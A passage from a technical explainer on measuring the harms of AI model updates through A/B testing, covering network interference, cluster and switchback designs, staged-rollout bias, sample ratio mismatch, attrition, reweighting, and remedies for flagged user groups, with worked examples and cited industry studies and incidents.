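If users mainly affect people in their own team, the company can give the same model to the whole team. Suppose the spillover in the first example comes only from teammates. Teams with the update would then be 4 points worse off and teams without it would be unaffected, so the test would show the effect of a full release.

Business accounts are already clusters of this kind. On a social network, the company has to build clusters from records of who interacts with whom, and some connections will still cross between clusters. If 10% of each user's contacts have the other model, the average harm is 3.8 points with the updated model and 0.2 with the old one, so the test measures 3.6 points instead of 4.

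Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, measured how much the design matters at Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform where they work. They divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters averaging 5,045 people. Then they ran two side-by-side tests of a change meant to encourage people to share videos, using 2% of users in total.

| Increase relative to the control group | Users randomised separately | Clusters randomised |
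|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Users who shared something | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Users who sent a message | 1.9% | 5.0% |

Someone who receives a video may share one in return, so treated users also raised sharing in the control group. When Kuaishou randomised users individually, only about half of the shares that treated users sent to others in the test went to treated users, compared with about 90% when it randomised clusters of users.

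The gap between the two designs is large, though Min and colleagues don't give an interval for it. Even the cluster test may have understated the effect. Across the platform, only 44.7% of shares stayed within a cluster, so many shares from test users probably went to people outside the test.

In an Airbnb test of guest fees, interference made the estimated effect too large. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) compared randomising listings separately with randomising them in clusters. Higher fees reduced bookings, but some guests who avoided the more expensive listings could book a control listing instead, which widened the difference in bookings between the two groups. Holtz and colleagues attributed 32.6% of the estimate from separately randomised listings to interference. They treat this as a lower bound because clustering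 doesn't remove all the interference.

*SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) also reports that simple tests splitting products into two groups greatly exaggerated the effect of changes to advertising bids, whereas a clustered test's result was consistent with what happened after the launch.

A company therefore can't assume that interference makes its tests conservative, and it may not be able to detect the bias. In a second Airbnb test, of an algorithm that suggested prices to hosts, interference seemed to account for 54% of the estimated effect. But the difference between the designs was not statistically significant, because the test was large enough to detect only the most extreme bias.

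Good clusters can be difficult to build. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes LinkedIn's attempts to measure how a change for viewers affects the creators whose posts they see. Initially, 30.0% of creators' interactions were with viewers in the opposite group. LinkedIn tried dropping the 85% of creators with the most spillover, but this only reduced the figure to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers still interacted with the remaining creators.

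LinkedIn then removed the worst creators a few at a time and reassigned their viewers after each step. This reduced the figure to less than 10%. In the first example, 30% mixing would give an estimate of 2.8 points, and 10% mixing would give 3.6. But the remaining creators were not typical of the platform, so Su and Yan had to reweight the results.

### Switching everyone between models over time

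Clusters don't help if all users share the same computers. The company can instead run a switchback test, which gives everyone the updated model in some periods and the old one in others, in random order. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes how companies such as DoorDash and Lyft use these tests, often with a separate schedule for each region.

A switchback would suit an outcome such as response time, which recovers quickly once the old model returns, but it works badly if effects last. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the example of taxi pricing, where drivers' locations may still reflect the previous rule after a switch. Distress or dependency could outlast a change of model in the same way, and so could the effects of feedback that the company has already used for training.

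The other problem is the small number of periods. A four-week test with daily switches has only 28 independently randomised units, even if millions of people use the product. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty, because precision depends much more on the number of periods and regions than on the number of users. The uniform band also can't be applied directly to a switchback's users, because its theory requires every set of n₁ users to be equally likely to get the update.

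### Varying the share of users who get the update

A company can also measure the spillover by giving the update to different shares of users in different clusters. It first randomly assigns each cluster a share, such as 25% or 75%, and then randomly chooses that share of users within the cluster. In the first example, if the spillover stays within clusters, the average harm would be:

| Share of cluster with the update | Users with the update | Users with the old model | Difference |
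|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | – | – |

The difference within each cluster is 2 points, but users on the old model become worse off as more of their neighbours get the update. The company can read the spillover from the column for old-model users, and the effect of a full release by comparing the top and bottom rows. It should run the clusters at the same time, because raising the share from week to week would mix the spillover with the effects of anything else that changed.

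Even an ordinary test contains some variation of this kind, because chance gives the updated model to more users in some teams than in others. *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference* (Zhang and Imai, 2023) uses this variation to estimate the average outcome under any rule for deciding who gets a treatment. The method assumes that clusters are independent draws from a population and that people affect only others in their own cluster.

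The simplest approach would use only the teams whose assignments match the rule exactly. If the company flips a coin for each user, everyone in a team of 20 gets the update in only about one team in a million. Zhang and Imai avoid the need for exact matches by assuming that effects within a team add up, so each colleague who gets the update changes a user's expected outcome by some amount, regardless of who else gets it. The amount can differ for every pair of people, so an influential colleague can matter more.

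With coin flips, their estimator weights each team's average outcome by

1 + (members whose model matches the rule) − (members whose model does not).

To estimate the effect of a full release, the company computes this for the rule "everyone gets the update", then for "nobody does", and subtracts. Suppose users work in pairs, and each person suffers 2 points of direct harm from having the update and 2 more if their partner has it:

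| Who has the update | Share of pairs | Average harm in the pair | Difference between the weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 4 | 3 − (−1) = 4 | 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4 |
| One | 50% | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 25% | 0 | −1 − 3 = −4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4 points, which is the correct effect of a full release. The ordinary comparison of users in the same test would give 2 points.

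The estimate can be badly wrong if effects aren't additive. Suppose the update harms people in a team of five by 4 points each, but only when all five have it, perhaps because anyone with the old model would catch the mistakes. All five have the update in one team in 32, and the difference between that team's weights is 10, so the estimate is 10 × 4 / 32 = 1.25 points instead of 4. In some of Karlsson and colleagues' simulations with more than ten items per buyer, the additive method was at least as biased as ignoring interference.

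Zhang and Imai use their estimator to find good treatment rules and prove a limit on how much worse the chosen rule can be than the best one available. They applied it to school attendance under a cash transfer programme in Colombia. Their method could estimate the harm from releasing an update to everyone, or to everyone except a particular group, but it does not provide a confidence band over groups of every size.

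### What clustering does to precision

People in the same team tend to have similar outcomes, perhaps because they share a manager or do the same kind of work. If the company gives a whole team the same model, 20 members provide less information than 20 unrelated users. With m users in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the average effect is multiplied by about

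1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With clusters of 20 users and a within-cluster correlation of 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so a confidence interval has to be about 40% wider. A million users then provide about as much information as 513,000 independent ones.

Large clusters can increase the variance far more. With clusters of 5,045 people, the average at Kuaishou, a correlation of only 0.001 would multiply the variance by about six. Unequal cluster sizes increase it further. If the company's teams averaged 20 members with a standard deviation of 20, the factor of 1.95 would become 2.95.

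The cost for a smaller group depends on how many teammates are in it together. If the score spreads teammates randomly through the ranking, a user in the top 10% has on average only 1.9 teammates there instead of 19. If the score depends only on characteristics that the whole team shares, everyone in the team is in the group or nobody is. These are the factors for teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05:

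| Top fraction | Teammates spread through the ranking | Teammates ranked together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 1.48 | 1.95 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.95 |

A flat boundary would still have to allow for the noise in the largest groups, so it could be up to 40% wider at every group size. If the company ignored the clusters, its band would be too narrow and raise too many false alarms.

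The company can recover some precision by using data from before the test. Min and colleagues predicted the outcome of each group of clusters from past behaviour and removed the predictable part. In one analysis of how many users kept returning to Kuaishou, this reduced the variance by 94% and narrowed the 95% interval for the percentage change from [−0.32, 0.66] to [0.001, 0.24]. Under Li and Imai's theory, the company can similarly subtract a prediction from each user's outcome before computing the band, provided the prediction uses only information from before the test and a formula fixed in advance. The users must still be independent.

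### Uniform bands for clustered or interfering users

Nobody seems to have proved that a uniform band for score-ranked groups works when users are clustered or affect one another. *The Exact Variance of the Average Treatment Effect Estimator* (2025) provides intervals for clustered trials, but only for the average effect.

Uniform bands do exist for other curves:

- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Inference on Quantile Effects under Network Interference*, prove one for effects at different points in the distribution of outcomes. They compare people who have the same number of contacts but differ in their own treatment or in how many of their contacts are treated.
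- Sasaki and Zheng (2026), in *Inference for High-Dimensional Network Data*, construct bands showing how spillover varies with people's tendency to connect with others like themselves. Their theory requires one person's influence on another to fade quickly with distance in the network.
- *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* (2026) uses repeated resampling to build bands for effects on a distribution when some clusters are very large.

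These results suggest that a version for score-ranked groups is possible, but a company can't simply borrow their guarantees.

*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) addresses the closer question of how to choose a plan that doesn't harm a particular group. In the paper's simulation, a ride-hailing company pays drivers extra to work in some parts of New York, which can draw drivers away from neighbouring areas. The company has 8 to 16 plans and wants to protect the 46 areas with the longest waits. The method computes a lower bound for every plan at once, allowing for chance and for the bias that arises when the test rarely produced the exact mix of treated neighbours a plan requires.

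When a plan could be good overall but bad for the protected areas, a rule based on the estimates alone chose an unsafe plan in 16% of its selections. Kim and colleagues' method did so in 0.06%, although it chose no plan in about a quarter of the simulations. The method depends heavily on knowing who affects whom. When the simulation included spillovers that the method left out, the coverage of its 95% bounds usually fell to between 56% and 82%, and in the worst case to 13%. For some of these spillovers, more data led to more unsafe choices, because the bounds narrowed around the wrong values.

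A company with well-separated teams can still use Li and Imai's theorem by treating each team as one unit. It would score and rank the teams, randomly choose which get the update, and use each team's average outcome. The teams would have to be independent draws from a population, with no spillover between them, and meet the theorem's other conditions. The band would then include spillover within teams, and the company could use it to certify a harmed share of teams, but not particular harmed users inside them.

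In the earlier test of a million users, the sloped band was 1.9 percentage points wide for the top 1% of users. With 50,000 teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, it would be about 2.7 points wide for the top 1% of teams. If the company needs to rank individual users, it can randomise whole teams but evaluate only one randomly chosen member of each. Those users would be independent, but there would be only 50,000 of them, so the band for the top 1% would be about 8.5 points wide.

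## Uneven rollouts and unrepresentative samples

Even when users don't affect one another, a test can mislead a company because of who got the update or who took part, and a larger test doesn't fix either problem. If something other than chance influenced who got the updated model, the estimated effect may be wrong even for the test users. If assignment was random but the test users are unusual, an estimate that is right for them can still be wrong for the people who will eventually use the model.

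### How a staged rollout can create a false harm

Companies often release an update in stages so that a serious fault reaches few people. Suppose a million new users arrive each day, and the company randomly gives the update to 1% of them on day one and 50% on day two. Suppose also that the update has no effect on anyone, but 2% of day-one users and 4% of day-two users have a bad event whichever model they use, perhaps because people bring harder tasks on the second day.

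| | Users with the update | Bad events | Users with the old model | Bad events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 990,000 | 19,800 (2%) |
| Day two | 500,000 | 20,000 (4%) | 500,000 | 20,000 (4%) |
| Both days | 510,000 | 20,200 (3.96%) | 1,490,000 | 39,800 (2.67%) |

The pooled comparison shows a harm of 1.29 percentage points (95% interval 1.23 to 1.35) because 98% of the users with the update arrived on the worse day, compared with 34% of those with the old model.

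The uniform band does not protect against this bias, because it allows only for random error. Even if the company ranked users at random, it would find the same false harm throughout the ranking. With the boundary used earlier (intercept 0.5, slope 1.8), the band would be about 0.3 points wide for the top 10%, so the company would certify a harm of nearly one point in that group. If the worse day had come first, the same rollout would have made the update look 1.29 points better than it was and could have hidden a real harm.

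Yelp's *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (2021) gives a similar example. The share of visitors who see a new version rises from 10% in winter to 50% in spring, while the share who take a desired action rises from 15% to 30% in both groups. If traffic were equal in the two seasons, pooling them would give an action rate of 27.5% for the new version and 20.4% for the old one.

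In Simpson's paradox, a pooled comparison contradicts the comparisons within each part of the data. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a case from digital marketing, where an algorithm kept moving traffic towards whichever message seemed to be winning. It sent most people message A, although message B did better on most days.

The mix of users who arrive can also change over time. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates a fantasy football site where frequent visitors tend to arrive early in the week and prefer the new version, while infrequent visitors prefer the current one. One experimenter gave 10% of users the new version all week and correctly kept the current one. Another raised the share to 50% halfway through, pooled the data, and wrongly chose the new version.

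### Comparing users who had the same chance

The remedy is to compare users only with others who had the same chance of getting the update. In the first example, the difference is zero on each day, so any average of the two daily differences is also zero.

The company can get the same result by changing the pseudo-outcome. If eᵢ is user i's chance of getting the update, the new version is

ψ̂ᵢ = TᵢYᵢ / eᵢ − (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − eᵢ).

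*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting for experiments in which the chance of treatment varies between people and places.

The original formula uses the overall share of users with the update, 0.255, for everyone. It therefore multiplies each outcome by about 3.9 for users with the update and 1.3 for users with the old model. The new formula multiplies the outcomes of users with the update by 100 on day one and by 2 on day two. Their weighted event rate is

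(200 × 100 + 20,000 × 2) / 2,000,000 = 3%.

For users with the old model, it is

(19,800 / 0.99 + 20,000 × 2) / 2,000,000 = 3%.

The false harm is gone, but multiplying by 100 makes the estimate noisy. Its standard error for the whole sample is about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for day two alone, so weighting both days equally is less precise than ignoring day one.

Li and Imai's theorem also doesn't cover these weights, because it assumes that every set of n₁ users is equally likely to get the update. Separate coin flips satisfy this once the company knows n₁, but only if everyone has the same chance π. Any particular set of n₁ users then gets the update with probability

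π^(n₁) × (1 − π)^(n − n₁),

which is the same for every set of that size.

A change in π between days breaks this argument. Take one user from each day, and suppose that exactly one of them got the update. The probability that it was the day-two user is

(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 99%.

A company can avoid the problem by making the comparison group the same size as the group with the update. On day one, it would put 1% of users in each group and leave the other 98% out of the test. Everyone in the test then has a 50% chance of getting the update, whenever they arrive. The framework in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) keeps the groups equal in size to avoid Simpson's paradox.

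If the company didn't plan this, it can randomly discard 98 of every 99 old-model users from day one. The theorem then applies to the remaining sample, although 98% of it comes from day two.

Using only the last stage is simpler, but it can leave out frequent users because, as The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog explains, many of them have already joined the test by then. The last stage must also be long enough to cover any regular cycle, such as a week.

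Estimates may differ between rollout stages even when users are compared only within each stage. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a LinkedIn test in which the estimated effect shrank as more users got the treatment, a possible sign of spillovers.

### Checking the size of the groups

A sample ratio mismatch occurs when the split of users between the two models differs from the planned split by more than chance can plausibly explain. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's A/B tests had one. At LinkedIn, about 10% of tests that analysed only users who met some condition used to have one. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Vermeer reports knowing of no other company that has published such figures. Neither figure is specific to AI models.

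Microsoft withholds a test's results until the test passes a check on the number of users in each group. The check fails if chance would produce a mismatch that large in fewer than 1 in 2,000 tests. With a million users and a planned equal split, it fails when one group has more than about 501,740 users. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a version that stays valid when a company repeats the check during the test.

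A mismatch can reverse a result. Microsoft tested increasing the number of rotating cards in an image carousel on its MSN site from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. But the new version had engaged some people so much that bot-detection software removed them from the data. After the team fixed this, the result showed a significant increase in engagement.

*How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists lost usage records and incorrect assignment as other causes. Unstable identities can also be a problem. Microsoft describes a bug in 2020 that gave some users duplicate device IDs. After it replaced those IDs, a test on the same product raised a mismatch alert. eBay found it easy to notice when the same user was in both groups but sometimes hard to find the cause of a mismatch, according to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022).

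Groups of equal size aren't necessarily alike. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes an advertising test in which people who rarely responded to adverts were more likely to be in the treatment group. The two groups had similar response rates overall, but the treatment group did better once the analysts compared similar people.

### Users who leave before the company measures the outcome

A harmful update may drive away the people it harms. Take the top 1% of users in a test of one million, with 5,000 on each model. The bad event happens to 100 people with the old model (2%) and 500 with the update (10%). If 400 of those 500 leave before the company records the event, the observed rate with the update is

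100 / 4,600 = 2.2%.

Almost all of the harm has disappeared from the data. A check of user counts across the whole test wouldn't detect the problem, because 499,600 users against 500,000 is well within the range of chance. The same check within the top 1% would detect it, because 4,600 against 5,000 is too large a difference to put down to chance. A company that plans to look for harm in top-ranked groups should check for mismatched counts there too. Even then, it could miss the problem if equal numbers of users left each model for different reasons.

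One solution is to count leaving as harm, so that everyone has a recorded result. In the example, 10% of users with the update would then have the bad event or leave, compared with 2% of users with the old model if none of them left. But this could mislead if people sometimes leave because they have finished what they came to do.

A more cautious company can assume that missing users with the update did not have the event and that missing users with the old model did. These assumptions can only make the update look less harmful, so a lower band on the completed data is still a valid lower bound for the true harm, provided the theorem's other conditions hold. Here the estimated harm would be zero, and the company couldn't certify anything. There seem to be no public figures on how often users leave tests of AI updates before the company measures their outcomes.

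### Users who don't get or keep their assigned model

Some users never receive the version the company assigned them. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues at Apple, 2022) gives the example of a shop adding videos to its app. Phones in the treatment group must download a file to show the video, but phones in the control group don't. If downloads fail where the internet connection is poor, comparing users whose downloads succeeded with the whole control group partly compares people with good connections to people with bad ones.

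The safe approach is to compare users by the version the company assigned them, called an intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of making the update available. If an update harms the people who use it by 2 points, but a quarter of those assigned to it never receive it, the average harm across everyone assigned to it is 1.5 points.

If people who dislike an update can switch back to the old model during the test, the test estimates the effect of an optional update. That estimate may understate the harm once the developer removes the old model, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT‑4o.

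An update may also matter only in some situations. Including people who never took a long break would dilute the estimated harm from the idle-session fault in Claude Code. A company could restrict the analysis to people who took such a break if it recorded breaks the same way for both models and the update didn't affect who took them. Wong and colleagues recommend recording each stage, from assignment to actual use, and checking the group sizes when users are assigned, when they receive the update and when they reach the situation where it matters.

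### Randomising conversations instead of users

Choosing a model at random for each conversation might work for an outcome that belongs to a single conversation, such as whether the chatbot completed a task. It works badly for distress or dependency, because almost every regular user would get both models. If each model is equally likely, someone who has ten conversations has a 99.9% chance of getting the updated model at least once.

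It also conflicts with two of the band's assumptions. One person's conversations are not independent draws from a population, and an earlier conversation can affect a later one, especially if the chatbot remembers it.

The average changes meaning as well, because people who talk more count more. Suppose 90% of users have two conversations a week and 10% have fifty. The heavy users are responsible for 74% of conversations. If the update harms light users by 1 point and helps heavy users by 0.5, the average over users is

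0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85,

which is a clear harm. If the effect in each conversation is the same size, the average over conversations is about

0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × (−0.5) = −0.11,

so the update looks beneficial.

The company could restore independence by evaluating one randomly chosen conversation from each user, but this would not remove effects that carry over from earlier conversations.

### Uneven exposure to the Claude bugs of 2025

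The difference between counting requests and counting people mattered in an incident at Anthropic. From August 5, 2025, a bug misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that the company had set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share rose after a routine change on August 29 to how the company spread requests across servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

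About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes an earlier Anthropic notice about "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The two descriptions are compatible because, if each request independently had a constant 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected.

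But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Imagine 1,000 people who each send 100 requests, 0.8% of which go wrong. If each request were routed independently, about 550 people would have at least one bad request, and most of them would have only one or two. If each person's requests all went to the same server, 8 people would have 100 bad requests each and the other 992 would have none. Anthropic's system was somewhere between these extremes, and Anthropic says that some users were affected more severely because the routing was sticky.

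Exposure to the bug wasn't randomised, so a company couldn't estimate the harm just by comparing affected users with everyone else. People who sent more requests were more likely to encounter the bug. Exposure also depended on which platform people used to reach Claude. At its peak, the bug affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and it affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. The comparison would mix the effect of the bug with differences between heavy and light users and between platforms.

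Two more bugs, from August 25 and 26, made the pattern harder to see. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, records the problem as resolved on September 17.

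A fault like this could also distort a properly randomised test. If the updated model ran on the faulty servers more often than the old one, harm caused by the servers would look like an effect of the update.

### When the test users are unusual

Li and Imai's guarantee applies to the population from which the test users are independently drawn, which may not be the population the company cares about. Wong and colleagues note that people with the newest version of an app may be early adopters or more active users. If a company releases an update first to paying customers or to one country, the test excludes everyone else. This can matter a great deal because an update's effects can vary between groups. In the software test that Adam and colleagues analysed, the update harmed users in some regions and helped those in others.

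Heavy users are also overrepresented in short tests because they arrive sooner. Wang, Huang and Han (2025), in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling*, describe a nine-day test of a new search algorithm at WeChat, the Chinese social media platform, with 333,870 participants. The algorithm favoured content that people had used in the previous week. It seemed to increase clicks for the first four days, but from the fifth day there was no significant effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm worked better for active users, because it had more of their recent behaviour to use, and that these users joined first.

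An unrepresentative sample also changes what a "top fraction" means. Suppose the earlier update, which harms light users and helps heavy ones, is tested briefly on a sample where heavy users are 40% of the people, although they are only 10% of all users. A good score would rank the light users first, making them the top 60% of the test sample but the top 90% of the whole user base. The company should therefore describe a certified group by its score cutoff as well as its size.

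The effect on each person can change too. In a novelty effect, people react strongly to something new, then the reaction fades. Harm could also grow, for example if dependency takes months to develop. To tell these changes apart from a change in who has joined, the company can follow the people who joined on one day and see how the difference between the models changes over time. Wang and colleagues thought users' reactions were unlikely to shift in this way in the WeChat test because users would hardly notice what was being tested.

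After the test, new kinds of people may start using the product, or the company may change the model again. OpenAI changed the standing instructions of its April 2025 update within days of the launch. A harm certified using data from before that change might not occur in the patched version.

### Reweighting the test users

If the company knows how the test users differ from all users, it can give more weight to the underrepresented ones. In the short test above, the average effect is

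0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 points.

Heavy users are four times as common in the test as in the user base, so each gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Each light user gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The weighted average is

0.4 × 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.85 points,

which is the correct average for all users. The price is some precision. With these weights, a million test users provide about as much information as 730,000 equally weighted ones.

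Li and Imai don't discuss this use of weights, but their theorem appears to allow it. They extend the band to outcomes transformed by a preset formula that uses people's characteristics, and multiplying by a known weight is one such transformation. The company must then rescale the result for each group. For light users, the weighted harm is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 points. Multiplying by their share of the test and dividing by their share of all users gives 1.5 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 1 point, their true average harm. Using weights estimated from the evaluation sample itself would require a further proof.

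WeChat's method updates the weights as people join. It estimates each kind of user's chance of having joined the test so far and gives more weight to those with a low chance. Wang and colleagues divide a test into three stages. At first, some kinds of user are too rare for any weights to help, so the researchers advise against stopping the test. Later, weighting can correct the difference between the sample and the population, and eventually the two are similar enough that weighting is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues report that, across 600 WeChat experiments, the method increased the rate of correctly identified effective changes by 28% to 37% and reduced the false positive rate by 17% to 29%.

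Reweighting works only if people with the same recorded characteristics would respond similarly in the test and elsewhere. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined this with data from 680 studies at 65 sites. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, confidence intervals for effects at other sites still contained the true result less often than they should.

*Beyond Reweighting* measured the differences between sites on a standardised scale and found that the part recorded characteristics couldn't explain was often no larger than the difference in those characteristics. A company could therefore use the difference in recorded characteristics between its test users and its other users as a rough guide to how much wider its intervals should be. But these studies did not test AI updates, so the pattern may not hold there.

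### How different would the missing users have to be?

When some users are missing entirely, the company can ask how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the test certifies an average harm of 1 point in a high-scoring group, but 30% of the people in that group live in countries outside the test. If x is the average effect on those people, the average for the whole group is at least

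0.7 × 1 + 0.3x.

This falls to zero only if x is about −2.3, so the update would have to help the missing people more than twice as much as it harms the others. Whether that is plausible is a judgement about the countries, and adding more test users won't settle it.

Boyarsky and colleagues offer a more detailed method for cases where the setting changes the effect. Suppose a company tests an update in two countries. In the first, most people write in English and use the chatbot on a computer, and the average harm is 1 point. In the second, most people write in another language and use a phone, and the average harm is 2.2 points. The company wants to predict the harm in a third country, where people write in another language but use computers.

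If the contributions of language and device add up, the test shows that together they increase the harm by 1.2 points, but not how much each contributes. The harm in the third country could therefore be anything. If the company assumes that neither feature changes the effect by more than 1 point, language must contribute between 0.2 and 1 point, so the harm in the third country is between 1.2 and 2 points.

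These limits depend on the assumption, so Boyarsky and colleagues recommend varying it and reporting how the range changes. A limit of 0.8 points per feature would narrow the range to between 1.4 and 1.8 points. A limit below 0.6 would contradict the results, because the two features together couldn't account for the 1.2-point difference. The method doesn't check whether the contributions add up, so it would miss a harm that occurs only when people write in another language on a computer.

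Adding places helps only if they provide new comparisons. In Boyarsky and colleagues' main application, microcredit experiments in six countries provide at most five comparisons for predicting the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but the model has nine terms for differences between countries. More borrowers in the same six countries would make each country's estimate more precise but would not add a sixth comparison.

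## Acting on a flagged group

A certified group includes only people who took part in the test. To protect future users, the company can use a score cutoff. If the analyst certifies the top 10% in a test of 100,000 users, the cutoff is the score of the user ranked 10,000th, and the company flags anyone whose score is at least that high.

Li and Imai's guarantee does not quite cover this rule, because it applies to the top 10% of the population and the rule's cutoff comes from the sample. The rule may therefore flag slightly more or less than 10% of the population. With 100,000 test users, the true share flagged is between 9.75% and 10.25% with about 99% probability. A cautious company can use the lowest bound for any group size in that range, which adds one percentage point to the error rate. With 149 people, as in the prostate cancer trial, the range for a group of 25% would be about 16%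 to 34%.

Users' scores also change. Someone who joined last week will no longer be a newcomer in two months, so the company has to decide whether to fix each user's status at release or keep recalculating it. If it recalculates, the update can move people across the cutoff by changing how they use the product.

*Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta checks whether groups are stable before giving different users different ranking settings. For each characteristic it might use to group users, Meta's system calculates the share of users who change group within six months. Meta excludes the characteristic if that share is more than 15%. When Meta divided users into two groups, about 2% switched for the most stable characteristics, 10% to 12% for a measure of engagement, and 30% for one product feature.

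### Choosing a remedy

The company could keep the old model for flagged users, warn them, change the update, or withdraw it from everyone. Suppose the update harms the flagged 10% by 1 point on average and helps everyone else by 0.2. These are the effects of each option compared with the old model:

| Option | Flagged users | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
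| Keep the old model for flagged users | 0 | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| Withdraw the update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release with a warning | +0.5 (assumed) | −0.2 | −0.13 |
| Change the update | 0 (assumed) | −0.1 (assumed) | −0.09 |

The original test provides evidence for the first three rows because it included both the update and the old model. A two-sided band also bounds the effect on everyone else, the users ranked below the cutoff. But nobody in the test received a warning or a changed update, so we can only guess at the effects of either, and a warning might halve the harm or do nothing.

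Keeping the old model for flagged users looks best here, but it has drawbacks that the harm outcome may not include. The company has to maintain two models, and flagged users miss any improvements the band did not cover. If the company can value the drawbacks of exempting each user in the same units as the harm, it can use Li and Imai's method to subtract them and get a band for the net harm.

To compare the remedies, the company can run a second test that randomly assigns new users who score above the cutoff to the old model, the update with a warning or the changed update. Ordinary pointwise intervals are enough because the group is now fixed in advance. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 2 points, about 250 users per option give an 80% chance of detecting a remaining harm of 0.5 points. If two comparisons share a 5% error rate, the company needs about 300. It can conclude that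 a remedy is safe only if the upper limit on the remaining harm is below its tolerance.

The second test doesn't need to expose anyone to the original update, but including that update would give a better estimate of the original harm, because groups chosen for their strong results tend to have exaggerated estimates. In Li and Imai's November 2026 analysis of the prostate trial, the patients selected with BART had an estimated gain of 29.5 months but a lower bound of 1.58. Finding out how far above 1.58 months the true gain lies would require data from new patients. Such follow-up seems to be rare. Bi and colleagues note that few of the applied studies they review test whether acting on differences between people improves outcomes.

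### Describing who is in the group

A score cutoff does not tell a product team what kind of people the update harms. One solution is to report the group's average characteristics. Li and Imai's method gives a uniform band for each characteristic, and their table for the patients selected with BART shows the format:

| Characteristic | Difference from the average patient | One-sided 90% limit |
|---|---|---|
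| Tumour size | +6.8 cm² | at least +1.9 |
| Stage and grade index | +1.8 | at least +1.1 |
| Weight | −4.6 units | at most −0.6 |

For a model update, the rows could be time since joining, weekly hours of use and the share of people who mainly use a phone. The three limits in the table have a combined error rate of up to 30%.

A group's average can also hide large differences between its members. If a group uses a chatbot for ten hours a week on average, half its members might use it for one hour and the other half for nineteen. A confidence band for the share of heavy users would help to show this.

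The other solution is a score that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. In the prostate trial, a causal tree selected patients younger than 71.5 with no history of cardiovascular disease. Their estimated gain was 43.4 months, with a lower bound of 0.62.

This rule is easy to explain, but it is based on only 26 patients in the evaluation sample. Short trees also fit the band's theory poorly because they give many people the same score. A company could instead use a tree to propose a group, then measure the harm to that group in a second test with an ordinary confidence interval.

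### Different models for different groups at Tencent and Meta

Ao, Fang and Xu (2026), in *RecSys Factory*, describe what happened after the Chinese technology company Tencent replaced a rule-based ranking of recommendations in a payment product with a machine-learning model. Among customers of one mobile carrier, revenue per thousand views rose by 10% to 31% in four regional groups and barely changed in three others. For a second carrier, Tencent's analysis identified nine groups in which the model was likely to reduce revenue, and an operator switched them back to the old rules. Ao and colleagues put the expected gain from switching back at 14% to 45% across the nine.

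They reported no confidence intervals within the groups and did not correct for examining several of them, so the gain could be partly due to chance. If a company compared twenty groups that a new model did not affect, and each estimate had a standard error of 10%, the nine worst groups would appear to lose about 8% on average. Tencent's figure was also a forecast, and it concerned revenue, which may not reflect harm to users. Randomly leaving some users in the nine groups on the new model would have shown whether switching back helped.

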